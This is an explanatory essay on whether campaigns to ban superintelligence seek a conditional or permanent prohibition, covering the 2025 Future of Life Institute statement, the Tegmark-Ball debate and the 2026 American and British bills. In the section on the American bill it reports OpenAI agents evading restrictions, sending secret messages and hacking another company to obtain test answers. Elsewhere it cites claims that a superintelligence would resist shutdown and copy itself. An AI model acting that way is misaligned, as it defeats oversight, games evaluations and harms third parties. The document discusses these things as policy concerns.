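# "Not yet" and "never" among advocates of banning superintelligence

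## Conditional, permanent and open-ended bans on superintelligence

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, including science, programming, persuasion and political strategy. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they aim to, and a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners want governments to ban it. These advocates disagree about whether the ban should ever end.

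In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signers call for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on 3 September 2026, announced a bill that would "permanently ban" the development and deployment of superintelligent AI. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wrote the bill with Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Unlike the statement's signers, they have not described any circumstances in which their ban could end.

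Advocates who say "not yet" would lift the ban once such conditions hold. Those who say "never" think humans should not build superintelligence even then, or that the conditions can never hold. Both camps can vote for the same bill today, so the disagreement is easy to miss. It starts to matter when somebody has to write down what would end the ban, or when a company claims to have met the conditions.

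### What a ban would cover

General AI can do a wide range of cognitive work and act on its own, whereas a chess program or a spam filter handles one kind of task. "Artificial general intelligence" usually refers more exactly to AI that could equal human reasoning, and superintelligence would exceed that, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains. The boundary is hard to place in practice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence.

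Most advocates of a ban would still allow tool AI, which does particular jobs under human direction, such as reading X-rays. The Future of Life Institute prefaced its statement with the hope that AI tools will bring health and prosperity. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of medical breakthroughs.

An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what the people it serves intend. An aligned AI is not necessarily good for everyone, since those people may be few or may intend harm. Alignment also differs from controllability, which means that people can correct the system or switch it off.

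A ban forbids an activity, while a moratorium, or pause, halts it for a fixed time or until somebody has finished a task. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence permanently but pause the most advanced AI below that level only until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, as Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

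Legislators do not all use "superintelligence" in the sense given above. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, applies the word to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and to any AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because matching human performance is enough, their ban would cover a good deal of general AI. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the British campaign group ControlAI, covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. Its test makes no comparison with human intellect. Two people who both want a permanent ban on superintelligence may therefore want to ban different systems.

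### How a text can treat its own end

A conditional ban includes the terms on which it may end. The 2025 statement has this form, but it is a petition, and a statute needs more detailed provisions. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, is an example, though it would restrict AI data centers rather than superintelligence. Construction would stop until Congress had passed laws requiring government approval of AI products before release, sharing the economic gains with workers, and protecting people near the sites from higher electricity bills and environmental harm. It could resume only if one of those laws also contained a provision that "expressly terminates" the moratorium. The bill thus separates the decision about whether the conditions hold from the decision about whether to go ahead.

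A permanent ban is one that its advocates present as having no end. The clearest example is the American bill of September 2026. Sanders's office used the word "permanently" in announcing it. Sanders and Casar left the word out of their summary, but they listed no end date or condition for lifting the ban.

An open-ended ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, but its drafters do not call it permanent. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction risk from AI, drafted the British bill this way. The bill would make developing superintelligence, as it defines the term, a crime punishable by up to life in prison. The ban has no time limit, although a minister's emergency order to an AI developer would lapse after six months unless the minister renewed it and gave Parliament reasons. A developer could not defend against a charge of intentional development by showing that the work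 was meant to bring benefits or that it followed a voluntary safety code. The bill offers companies no procedure for proving that a superintelligence is safe and getting permission to build it, so anyone who wanted permission would have to persuade Parliament to change the law.

A legislature cannot stop a later one from repealing an ordinary statute, so a "permanent" ban lasts only until enough members vote to end it. A future Congress could likewise lift a conditional ban even if none of its conditions had been met. The three forms are therefore nearly the same in law, and the differences between them are mostly political. Conditions give later legislators a list of things to check and give companies a target. Anyone who wants to end a ban that was passed as permanent has to argue that its drafters were wrong. An open-ended ban leaves later legislators to decide for themselves what counts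 as a good reason to end it.

As an ethical claim, "never" goes further than any legal ban. Someone who thinks torture is wrong does not think legalising it would make it right. Similarly, a person who holds that humans ought not to build superintelligence is making a claim about every future date. A statute can express that claim, but it cannot bind anyone after its own repeal.

A conditional ban can also turn out to be endless in practice. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a newsletter post about the 2025 statement, Zvi Mowshowitz explained why he had signed it. One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met the two conditions, and suspected that the statement was a way of stomping on AI "more or less forever". The comparison with past technologies is too sweeping, but the worry about the standard of proof is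 fair, because scientists would have to agree about the safety of something nobody has built yet. Mowshowitz has a lower standard in mind. He doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low but nonzero risk. Two people who signed the same statement could therefore expect the ban to last for very different lengths of time, and one of them might expect it never to end.

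### The reasons behind the wording

The wording of a ban does not reveal why somebody supports it. The reasons differ in what it would take to remove them.

The most common reason given for a ban is that superintelligence is not safe yet. Alex Sobel, the Labour member of Parliament who sponsors the British bill, argued in PoliticsHome that nobody will control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods", and that it would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. The bill has no expiry date, but this argument for it would lose its force if researchers found quite different methods that held up under hard testing.

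Other advocates believe that nobody can ever make superintelligence safe, because people cannot reliably control or align something much cleverer than they are. This is also a claim about how the world works, so a working method would refute it, and someone might find a mistake in the reasoning behind it. But its proponents expect neither, so evidence could change their minds only in principle. When an AI passes a demanding safety test, advocates who think superintelligence is not safe yet see progress towards ending the ban, while those who think safety is impossible see a system that has not failed yet and may suspect that the test was too easy.

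Other advocates think building superintelligence would be wrong even if it were safe and worked as intended. In the preamble to its statement, the Future of Life Institute listed economic obsolescence and losses of freedom, dignity and control among the concerns, alongside human extinction. Some of these concerns would remain even if the technical problem were solved. An obedient superintelligence could still leave people with no work that anybody needed them to do, and following its advice on every serious decision because the advice was always better. Safety research does not bear on whether that would be a good way for humans to live.

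A person can hold more than one of these views, and many probably do. Someone may believe both that superintelligence cannot be made safe and that building it is an affront to human dignity. Proof of safety would remove the first objection, but that person would still support a ban because of the second.

Several supporters of the September bills gave reasons that do not match the bills' wording. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, backed the American bill, which contains a permanent prohibition. But in the statement Cappelletti quoted, he called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is what a "not yet" supporter would say. Sen. Bernie Sanders is harder to place. His office quoted him as wanting to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control" and insisting that the people of the world must determine the future. Taken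 alone, those remarks would allow an exception for a system that humanity could control and had chosen to build, but the word "permanently" suggests that there would be none.

Most of these cases can be sorted by asking whether advocates would lift the ban if researchers showed that superintelligence was safe and the public agreed to it. Those who would lift it hold the "not yet" position. Those who would keep it hold the "never" position in its ethical form, since they would still refuse after everything the 2025 statement asks for had been met.

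The question works only if "safe" means no more than that the system does what the people it serves intend, that they can correct or stop it, and that it will not kill or overpower anyone against their wishes. A broader meaning can make the answer uninformative. For example, someone who counts the loss of human purpose as a danger will say that superintelligence is not safe, and will sound like an advocate of "not yet" while believing that no engineering could change that. Public agreement belongs in the question for a similar reason. Some people mainly object that a few companies are making this decision for everybody else, and a real public choice might satisfy them.

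People who think safety is impossible tend to resist the question, and may answer "yes, but that will never happen". This is in principle the same answer a "not yet" advocate gives, but in practice it supports a ban with no end in sight. It therefore belongs with "never", though it is the only version of that position that a discovery could overturn. The question is also weak because it is hypothetical, and a campaigner who needs support from both camps has good reason not to answer it.

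### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

The modern campaign began with a much smaller request. On 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and which would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not call for a pause on AI development in general. It cited human cloning and human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit) as technologies that society had already paused.

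The letter's signers asked for a six-month pause, but they also wrote that powerful AI should be developed only once people were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. There was no particular reason to expect that confidence within six months. They also raised a deeper question, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which six months of work on safety protocols could not answer. The oldest text in the campaign thus had temporary wording but included at least one concern that belongs to the "never" side.

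No leading laboratory paused. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported more than 30,000 signers and discussed what should happen next. Some people who were also worried about advanced AI thought the letter had done harm. Mowshowitz, who declined to sign, later wrote that opponents had used it for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. He also thought the letter weakened a better statement that the Center for AI Safety released in May 2023, whose signers ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and asked for no particular policy.

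The October 2025 statement dropped the time limit and kept conditions. Sanders quoted both it and the 2023 letter in the March 2026 data center bill, which was also conditional, but by September he was proposing a permanent ban. ControlAI published the British bill on 7 September, a day before Sobel was due to propose it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sanders and Casar unveiled theirs on 23 September. Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Cappelletti considered the American bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills like Sobel's, which members introduce without government backing, very rarely become law.

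AI has advanced faster than the legislation. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. According to an assessment that Mowshowitz (2026) summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI now does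 some of the research.

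## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its conditional wording

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, two and a half years after its letter asking for a six-month pause. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not tell anyone what to do. The institute wrote in the preamble that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge here means that people who hold a view also know that others hold it, so a legislator or researcher with private doubts can voice them without expecting to be alone.

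Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, said a month later in Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* that he had deliberately left out the legal detail. He argued that campaigners should first show that most people want some kind of restriction, which would give politicians a reason to work out the terms with experts.

The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and Mowshowitz saw 32,214 when he wrote his newsletter post. The latest dated count is in the institute's October 2025 newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, though the text under that headline gives "almost 65,000". The statement's own website has since shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō, but the page is undated. A list of open letters on the institute's site gives 134,015,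 with no breakdown, and dates the statement to September 2025. The statement website's figure of 71,390 is safer to use.

The signers' names drew more attention than their number. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI scientists, signed alongside Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the singer Kate Bush and the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti. So did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who was Donald Trump's strategist. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement was signed by several heads of AI companies, called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

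The signers had different reasons for signing. Tegmark, who had talked to many of the first signers, said in the debate that Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw losing control to a machine as a national security threat much like losing it to a foreign power. Bannon worried that American workers would become economically obsolete and live on handouts. Religious leaders spoke of human dignity, and some asked why they should support atheists who wanted to build a new god. Solving the control problem would address Mullen's objection but leave the others largely unresolved.

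### "Not lifted before" and "until"

The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and want it "not lifted before" two things exist. One is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the other is "strong public buy-in". Let L stand for "governments lift the ban", A for the scientific consensus and B for the public buy-in. The sentence then amounts to

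L → (A and B),

which means that governments may lift the ban only if both conditions hold. A and B are each necessary. The signers do not assert the converse, (A and B) → L, which would make the two conditions sufficient and commit governments to ending the ban once both held.

A minimum driving age works the same way. Nobody may drive before turning seventeen, but a seventeen-year-old must still pass the driving test, so the age limit is not a promise of permission to drive at seventeen.

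The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban that is not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It leaves open whether governments should lift the ban after that. Someone who wants a permanent ban can therefore sign it without contradicting herself, and so can a "not yet" supporter, who thinks governments should lift the ban once both conditions are met.

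Everyday usage favours the "not yet" reading. If a woman tells her friends that she will not speak to her brother before he apologises, they will assume that an apology would be enough, and may feel misled if she had already decided never to speak to him again. Philosophers of language call this an implicature, meaning something a speaker conveys without strictly stating it. A "never" supporter who signs the statement is relying on its literal wording, though many readers will take it to mean "not yet". Her position is consistent, but an opponent could fairly ask her to be more open about it.

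"Prohibited until A and B" would more strongly suggest to most people that the ban ends once both conditions are met, although on a very strict reading it might also leave open what happens afterwards. The institute has used both forms. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release written for the launch although the institute's website gives it a later date, paraphrased the demand as a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable" and has public buy-in. In March 2026 the institute publicised a longer list of principles, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The text of the declaration, which Ekō posted with its petition *Say No To Reckless AI*, has the same two conditions but says "prohibited until". The drafters would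 probably have kept "not lifted before" if they had chosen it to accommodate people who would never lift the ban. The earlier wording does accommodate them, but probably by accident.

A smaller change between the two texts may matter more to "not yet" supporters. Under the 2025 text, scientists had to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, and under the 2026 text only that it "can be done" safely. The 2025 wording is stricter because scientists might agree that a patient team with unlimited time could build superintelligence safely, but still doubt that companies racing each other would.

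The first condition also depends on what scientists believe about the safety of superintelligence, not on whether it is actually safe. If scientists agreed but were mistaken, governments could lift the ban too early while still meeting the condition. Or one laboratory could solve the safety problem but fail to convince the rest of the field, and the ban would stay. The condition also requires that superintelligence be developed "controllably", so an AI that was aligned but uncontrollable would not meet it.

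The second condition lets the public keep the ban in place for reasons unrelated to safety. Even if researchers solved the control problem and nearly every scientist accepted the solution, the ban would stay if the public still objected. The signers do not require any particular kind of reason. People may refuse because they expect to lose their work, think the project offends God, or distrust the handful of companies involved. But a person who objects on principle cannot veto superintelligence alone. If most of her fellow citizens come to support it, her remaining argument is that the text never committed her to lifting the ban.

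"Buy-in" is also a weaker word than "consent". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the launch press release that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it was acceptable, which suggests he had something like permission in mind. But companies can influence public opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signer and former OpenAI employee, recalled hearing people there say they needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let them build it. An advertising campaign might well produce strong public buy-in, and the statement's wording would not rule that out.

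### How signers have read it

People soon described the thirty-word statement in different ways. The institute called it a ban in its newsletter's headline, while the Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected both terms. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he wrote in a comment that Hardin included in the press release. He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its own developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Sydney who also signed, wrote in an essay for The Conversation, republished by Asia Times, that the statement unequivocally called for a global ban rather than a temporary pause like the one in 2023.

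Russell, one of the signers, would almost certainly support lifting the ban if researchers showed that superintelligence was safe and the public agreed. He treats the statement as only a requirement for safety measures, which a developer can meet. He does not mention public buy-in, so he may be willing to lift the ban on easier terms than the ones he signed.

Bengio's position is also "not yet". He wrote that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", people must work out scientifically how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people" and give the public a much stronger say. He evidently expects that they might advance some day. Jon Wolfsthal, who has worked at the National Security Council, wrote that nobody must unleash such a technology "until and unless" its developers know that it cannot escape human control. This too is a "not yet" condition, though a very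 demanding one, and it is much like the one scientists had already used about heritable genome editing.

The actor Stephen Fry comes closest to "never" among the well-known signers. He wrote that there is "simply no need" to reach for superintelligence, which he called "a frontier too far", and that it would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, no research can satisfy the first condition, so Fry is one of those who think safety is impossible. His remark that nobody needs superintelligence is a weak reason for a ban on its own, since few people would ban opera or mountaineering for being unnecessary, but it could be a good reason for refusing even a small risk. Fry does not say whether he would object to a superintelligence that people could control, presumably because he does not believe there could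 be one.

The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". The word "immoral" suggests he would object even if they were proven safe, but his previous sentence was about machines "that nobody knows how to control", and he may mean only that building those is immoral. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also thought superintelligence was unnecessary, and that it would probably break the "operating system of human civilization". An AI that escapes control could do that, but so could an obedient one that leaves people with nothing to decide. Both men lean towards "never" without clearly committing to it.

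Williams's comment is harder to classify as "not yet" or "never" than its tone suggests. She contrasts the statement with the pause letter, which named a minimum length, but a ban with conditions and no end date would also differ from a temporary pause in that way. ("Global" is her word, since the signers do not say which governments should act.) Better engineering might remove the dangers in her essay, such as an agent that is told to end climate change and decides to eliminate the species producing the greenhouse gases. She argues that medicine, science and education do not require "an uncontrollable superintelligence", but does not say what she would think of a controllable one.

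Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, also signed. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* recalls his Nobel speech, in which he criticised companies for chasing short-term profits and asked for "urgent and forceful attention" to AI safety. He was speaking about AI safety in general and did not say what he would want once it had been achieved. "Not yet" is the natural guess, because someone whose main concern is safety will usually want a ban until the problem is solved.

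Some comments can't be classified as "not yet" or "never". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads", and said this was what companies really meant by superintelligence. His objections were to a different technology. Prince Harry wrote that the test of progress would be "not how fast we move, but how wisely we steer", which almost anyone could agree with. This isn't very surprising, because the signers were writing a few lines for a press release, and hardly any of them were trying to explain when they would want the ban to end. A signature is evidence that someone opposes building superintelligence now, but usually not of much else.

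### Ball's objection and Tegmark's reply

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, criticised the statement on X soon after it appeared. He and Tegmark argued about it at length in an episode of the podcast Doom Debates released on 21 November 2025.

Ball's main argument was that the ban would prevent its first condition, a scientific consensus on safety, from being met. Researchers cannot find out by speculation whether superintelligence is safe, he said. They have to build "at least big parts of it" and study it under constraints. But the ban covers development, so if everybody obeys it, nobody can do the research needed for a consensus, and "not yet" becomes "never". If governments let an approved group do the research, he argued, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology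 in the world. Ball feared "a global governmental cartel". This danger mattered to him because he put the chance of an AI takeover well below 1% and thought tyranny much more likely.

In the earlier exchange on X, which Mowshowitz reports, Ball had said that he would have stayed silent if the statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever". The condition troubled him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had imagined that the drafters added the condition as a compromise to please people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would have complained about "ever" too. He may be right, but Ball's remark makes some sense. A flat "never" can pass as a statement of values, but a ban with conditions invites people to ask who will check them and what research is allowed in the meantime.

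Tegmark replied that a good law would not need to define superintelligence or ban it by name. Legislators would list the harms that society will not accept, and companies would have to show independent experts that their systems were unlikely enough to cause them. If a company could not show that its product would not overthrow the US government, the regulator would reject it and say "Come back when you can." He compared this with drug approval. After the thalidomide disaster, he argued, a rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would have been foolish, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators ask companies to measure all the side effects and then weigh them against the benefits. He also said that before building a nuclear reactor, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

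Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban, and Tegmark did not really dispute it. Licensing does make it easier to picture how the prohibition could end, since a company can apply and a regulator can approve. But the comparison with medicines does not answer Ball's objection, because a pharmaceutical company has already made the drug and given it to volunteers by the time it asks for approval. An AI company following the same procedure would build a superintelligence before applying for permission to sell it, and if Tegmark is right about the danger, that could be too late.

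The reactor comparison fits better, because a reactor needs permission before it is built. Engineers can estimate the risk of a new reactor because they understand the physics and have experience with earlier reactors and their parts. Whether Ball is right depends on how much researchers can learn about a superintelligence from weaker AI. They could reach a consensus without anyone breaking the ban if its behaviour follows predictably from that of weaker systems. But if a system behaves differently once it is clever enough to outwit its testers, even thorough experiments on weaker ones will leave some of its behaviour untested.

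Tegmark and three graduate students at MIT studied recursive scalable oversight, a popular plan for controlling superintelligence in which people use AI systems to help them supervise still more capable ones. They calculated that control fails 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. They did this without building a superintelligence, so some useful safety research is clearly possible under a ban. But a discouraging result is easier to accept from a calculation alone. If the calculation had shown the plan working, other scientists would reasonably have asked what it had left out. Ball's objection is therefore much stronger against attempts to show that superintelligence is safe than against attempts to show that it is dangerous.

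There are also options between stopping all research and creating a cartel. Tegmark pointed out that laboratories studying dangerous pathogens need special facilities and prior approval, and asked why AI research has nothing similar. Many such laboratories exist, and none has a monopoly. Mowshowitz reads the ban narrowly, as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence, so ordinary AI research could continue and might supply much of the evidence. Neither suggestion fully solves the problem. Approved work on a superintelligence is still development, which the signers want prohibited, so advocates would have to write into the law an exception for a system that might be harder to contain than a virus.

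Ball has shown that "not yet" supporters need to say which experiments they would permit. If they would permit none, they may in practice be asking for the same thing as the "never" camp, though he has not shown that a conditional ban must last forever. Those who would never build superintelligence can accept his argument. Some of them think the first condition will never be met anyway, for reasons other than a shortage of experiments.

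Tegmark's licensing scheme would have independent experts weigh harms and benefits, but it omits the statement's second condition, public agreement. Neither debater dwelt on this. Ball would have preferred to leave that condition out. He said he would not be much concerned if nine judges voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support such a law. He was worried that a panel of union representatives and other interested parties might block a harmless and useful model because it displaced jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that their system will not overthrow the government. That requirement would do very little to address the objections he had just described from many of the signers.

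It is also unclear whether Tegmark's own position is "not yet" or "never". He took the "not yet" position when he said it would be better to build only controllable tools for twenty years if superintelligence could then be built safely. In his closing statement, he said that once superintelligence existed, nobody could earn any money, by definition, and everyone would depend on handouts from a government or a technology executive. He wanted a future in which people keep AI as a tool. This is an argument for never building superintelligence, because making it safe would not restore anyone's wages, though he may not accept that conclusion.

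### Consensus and buy-in without a measure

The statement does not specify how to tell when either condition has been met. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean nine in ten AI researchers or two in three. It could include or exclude employees of the companies that want to build superintelligence, who know the systems best and have the most to gain. The statement also does not specify how safe scientists must agree superintelligence will be, and Fry presumably would not believe any estimate.

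"Strong public buy-in" raises similar difficulties. A poll, a referendum and a legislative vote can produce different results, and a superintelligence built in California would affect people in Lagos who had no vote there. Public opinion can also turn against superintelligence after a ban has ended, and the signers do not say whether governments should then reinstate the ban. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the 64% reported in the poll that the institute released with the statement combined people who wanted development suspended until the technology was proven safe with people who wanted it banned outright, so the poll would not help much in judging buy-in.

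*Debating Superintelligence*, a DebateUS guide for debaters, raises the same suspicion as Mowshowitz's reader. It concludes that the statement "functionally encodes a permanent ban", which will end only if someone persuades people to lift it even though its conditions haven't been met. This is slightly overstated, because the signers ask for "broad" consensus and "strong" support, not unanimity, and scientists have reached broad agreement on many questions without settling every doubt. But the guide is right that whoever defines these terms will greatly influence how long the ban lasts.

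Tegmark called the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". He argued on X that people agreed child labour was wrong before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour", and in the debate he made the same point about laws against child pornography. The blogger Scott Alexander also defended vague statements of intent, arguing that they show people care and that others can then come up with plans. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

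The comparison with child labour supports leaving the definition of superintelligence for later. It gives less support to vague conditions for ending the ban, because the campaigners against child labour did not propose to allow it again once enough experts and voters were comfortable with it. They could leave the details to legislators because they agreed that the practice should stop for good, whereas the signers of the 2025 statement have not agreed that the ban should be permanent.

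## The American and British bills of September 2026

Tegmark advised showing first that people want a restriction, then letting politicians work out the terms. In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Washington, and Alex Sobel proposed a bill in the House of Commons. Both bills would define superintelligence, make building it a crime and have the government seek a worldwide ban. The 2025 statement set conditions for lifting a ban, but neither the American sponsors' summary nor the draft behind the British bill includes those conditions or any others.

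### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar argued for their bill mainly from recent failures of control. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios reports that this happened during a safety exercise, and that the agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment. An incident like this is a good reason to stop companies from building anything stronger now, but a much weaker reason to stop them for ever, since engineers might one day learn how to prevent it.

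A system that met either part of Sanders and Casar's definition would be illegal. It would meet the human-performance test if it only matched people across a broad range of tasks, and the disempowerment test if it could overthrow or undermine the US government.

The human-performance test also covers a system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach that level. Developers often train a model to refuse certain requests or hold back certain abilities, and outsiders can sometimes undo this with a little retraining. Such restraints would not exempt a model from the ban. The sponsors do not explain how much work counts as easy, and the answer will probably change as the tools for modifying models improve.

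The announcement and the summary differ slightly on what the ban covers. Sanders's office said it covers systems that "surpass human intelligence", while the summary also includes systems that only match it. The office also included systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". Sanders and Casar leave that ability out of the definition in the summary. Instead, a new federal agency would supervise its removal, along with the removal of abilities such as unauthorised hacking. So a model that could resist shutdown would be illegal under the ban as announced, but under the summary its developer could apparently keep the model once that ability was removed.

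The condition for ending the pause on advanced AI below the level of superintelligence is mostly administrative. The pause would end once the agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Nobody would have to find that advanced AI had become safe, and the sponsors do not mention a vote or any other test of public opinion. A president could shorten the pause by filling the agency quickly and having it issue minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving the top posts empty.

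Once the rules existed, the agency would monitor the most advanced models throughout their development and use, advised by a board of AI experts. This resembles the licensing scheme that Tegmark described to Ball, except in how it treats superintelligence. Tegmark's regulator would tell a company with an unproven superintelligent system to return with better evidence, while the agency in the American bill would supervise the system's destruction.

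A company that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves it, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* repeats the comparison.

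The nuclear comparison is slightly awkward for people who think nobody should ever build superintelligence, because the United States forbids its citizens to make nuclear weapons while keeping thousands of its own. Sanders and Casar say that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. That seems to include the Pentagon, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, so a careful drafter would name the government.

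The bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through treaties, work with allies and measures such as export controls. The summary includes no conditions under which other countries might later agree to end a worldwide ban.

### Where "permanently" appears

Sanders's office announced the ban as permanent on 3 September. Axios noted that the bill's full text had not yet been released, and the sponsors' summary does not include the word "permanent". Congress could repeal the ban with or without that word, so it would matter mainly as a sign to judges and later politicians of what the sponsors had wanted.

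The sponsors' other proposals are better evidence of their intentions. The official title of Sanders's March 2026 data center bill, as given by the U.S. Senate, describes a moratorium "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The September bill's pause on advanced AI also has an "until", and Sanders and Casar put that pause beside the superintelligence ban in the same one-page summary. Sanders evidently knows how to write a temporary restriction, so the sponsors are unlikely to have left the ban without an end by accident.

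### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI wrote the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as a first step toward an international agreement, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Stan (2026) explains in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that Sobel introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short speech in favour of a new law. An MP who uses this procedure does not need to have the bill's full text ready.

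Parliament calls Sobel's bill the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, dropping the word "Security" from ControlAI's title. Otherwise, the parts that journalists and lawyers have quoted follow ControlAI's draft closely. Stan quotes the same stated purpose, and the definition quoted by Pinsent Masons differs only in having "capability" where ControlAI wrote "capabilities". The draft contains errors that will need correcting. For example, the penalty for developers who ignore required precautions wrongly refers to a subsection about the minister's duty to review those precautions.

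ControlAI's definition covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage" to British security by overpowering or evading the authorities, so a system could meet it even if it were worse than most people at unrelated tasks.

A person would commit an offence by intentionally developing such a system, by helping to develop one, or by doing either with reckless disregard for the risk. Deploying or operating one would also be an offence. Individuals could get life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with further daily fines if it continued the offence. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model, its training data and the hardware used to make it, unless investigators needed them as evidence.

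The offences cover work on AI well below superintelligence. ControlAI lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it with little or no real human direction. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. If a developer's work had produced such an improvement, a court considering a charge of recklessness would presume there had been a substantial risk. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have to consider this whenever it trained a better model.

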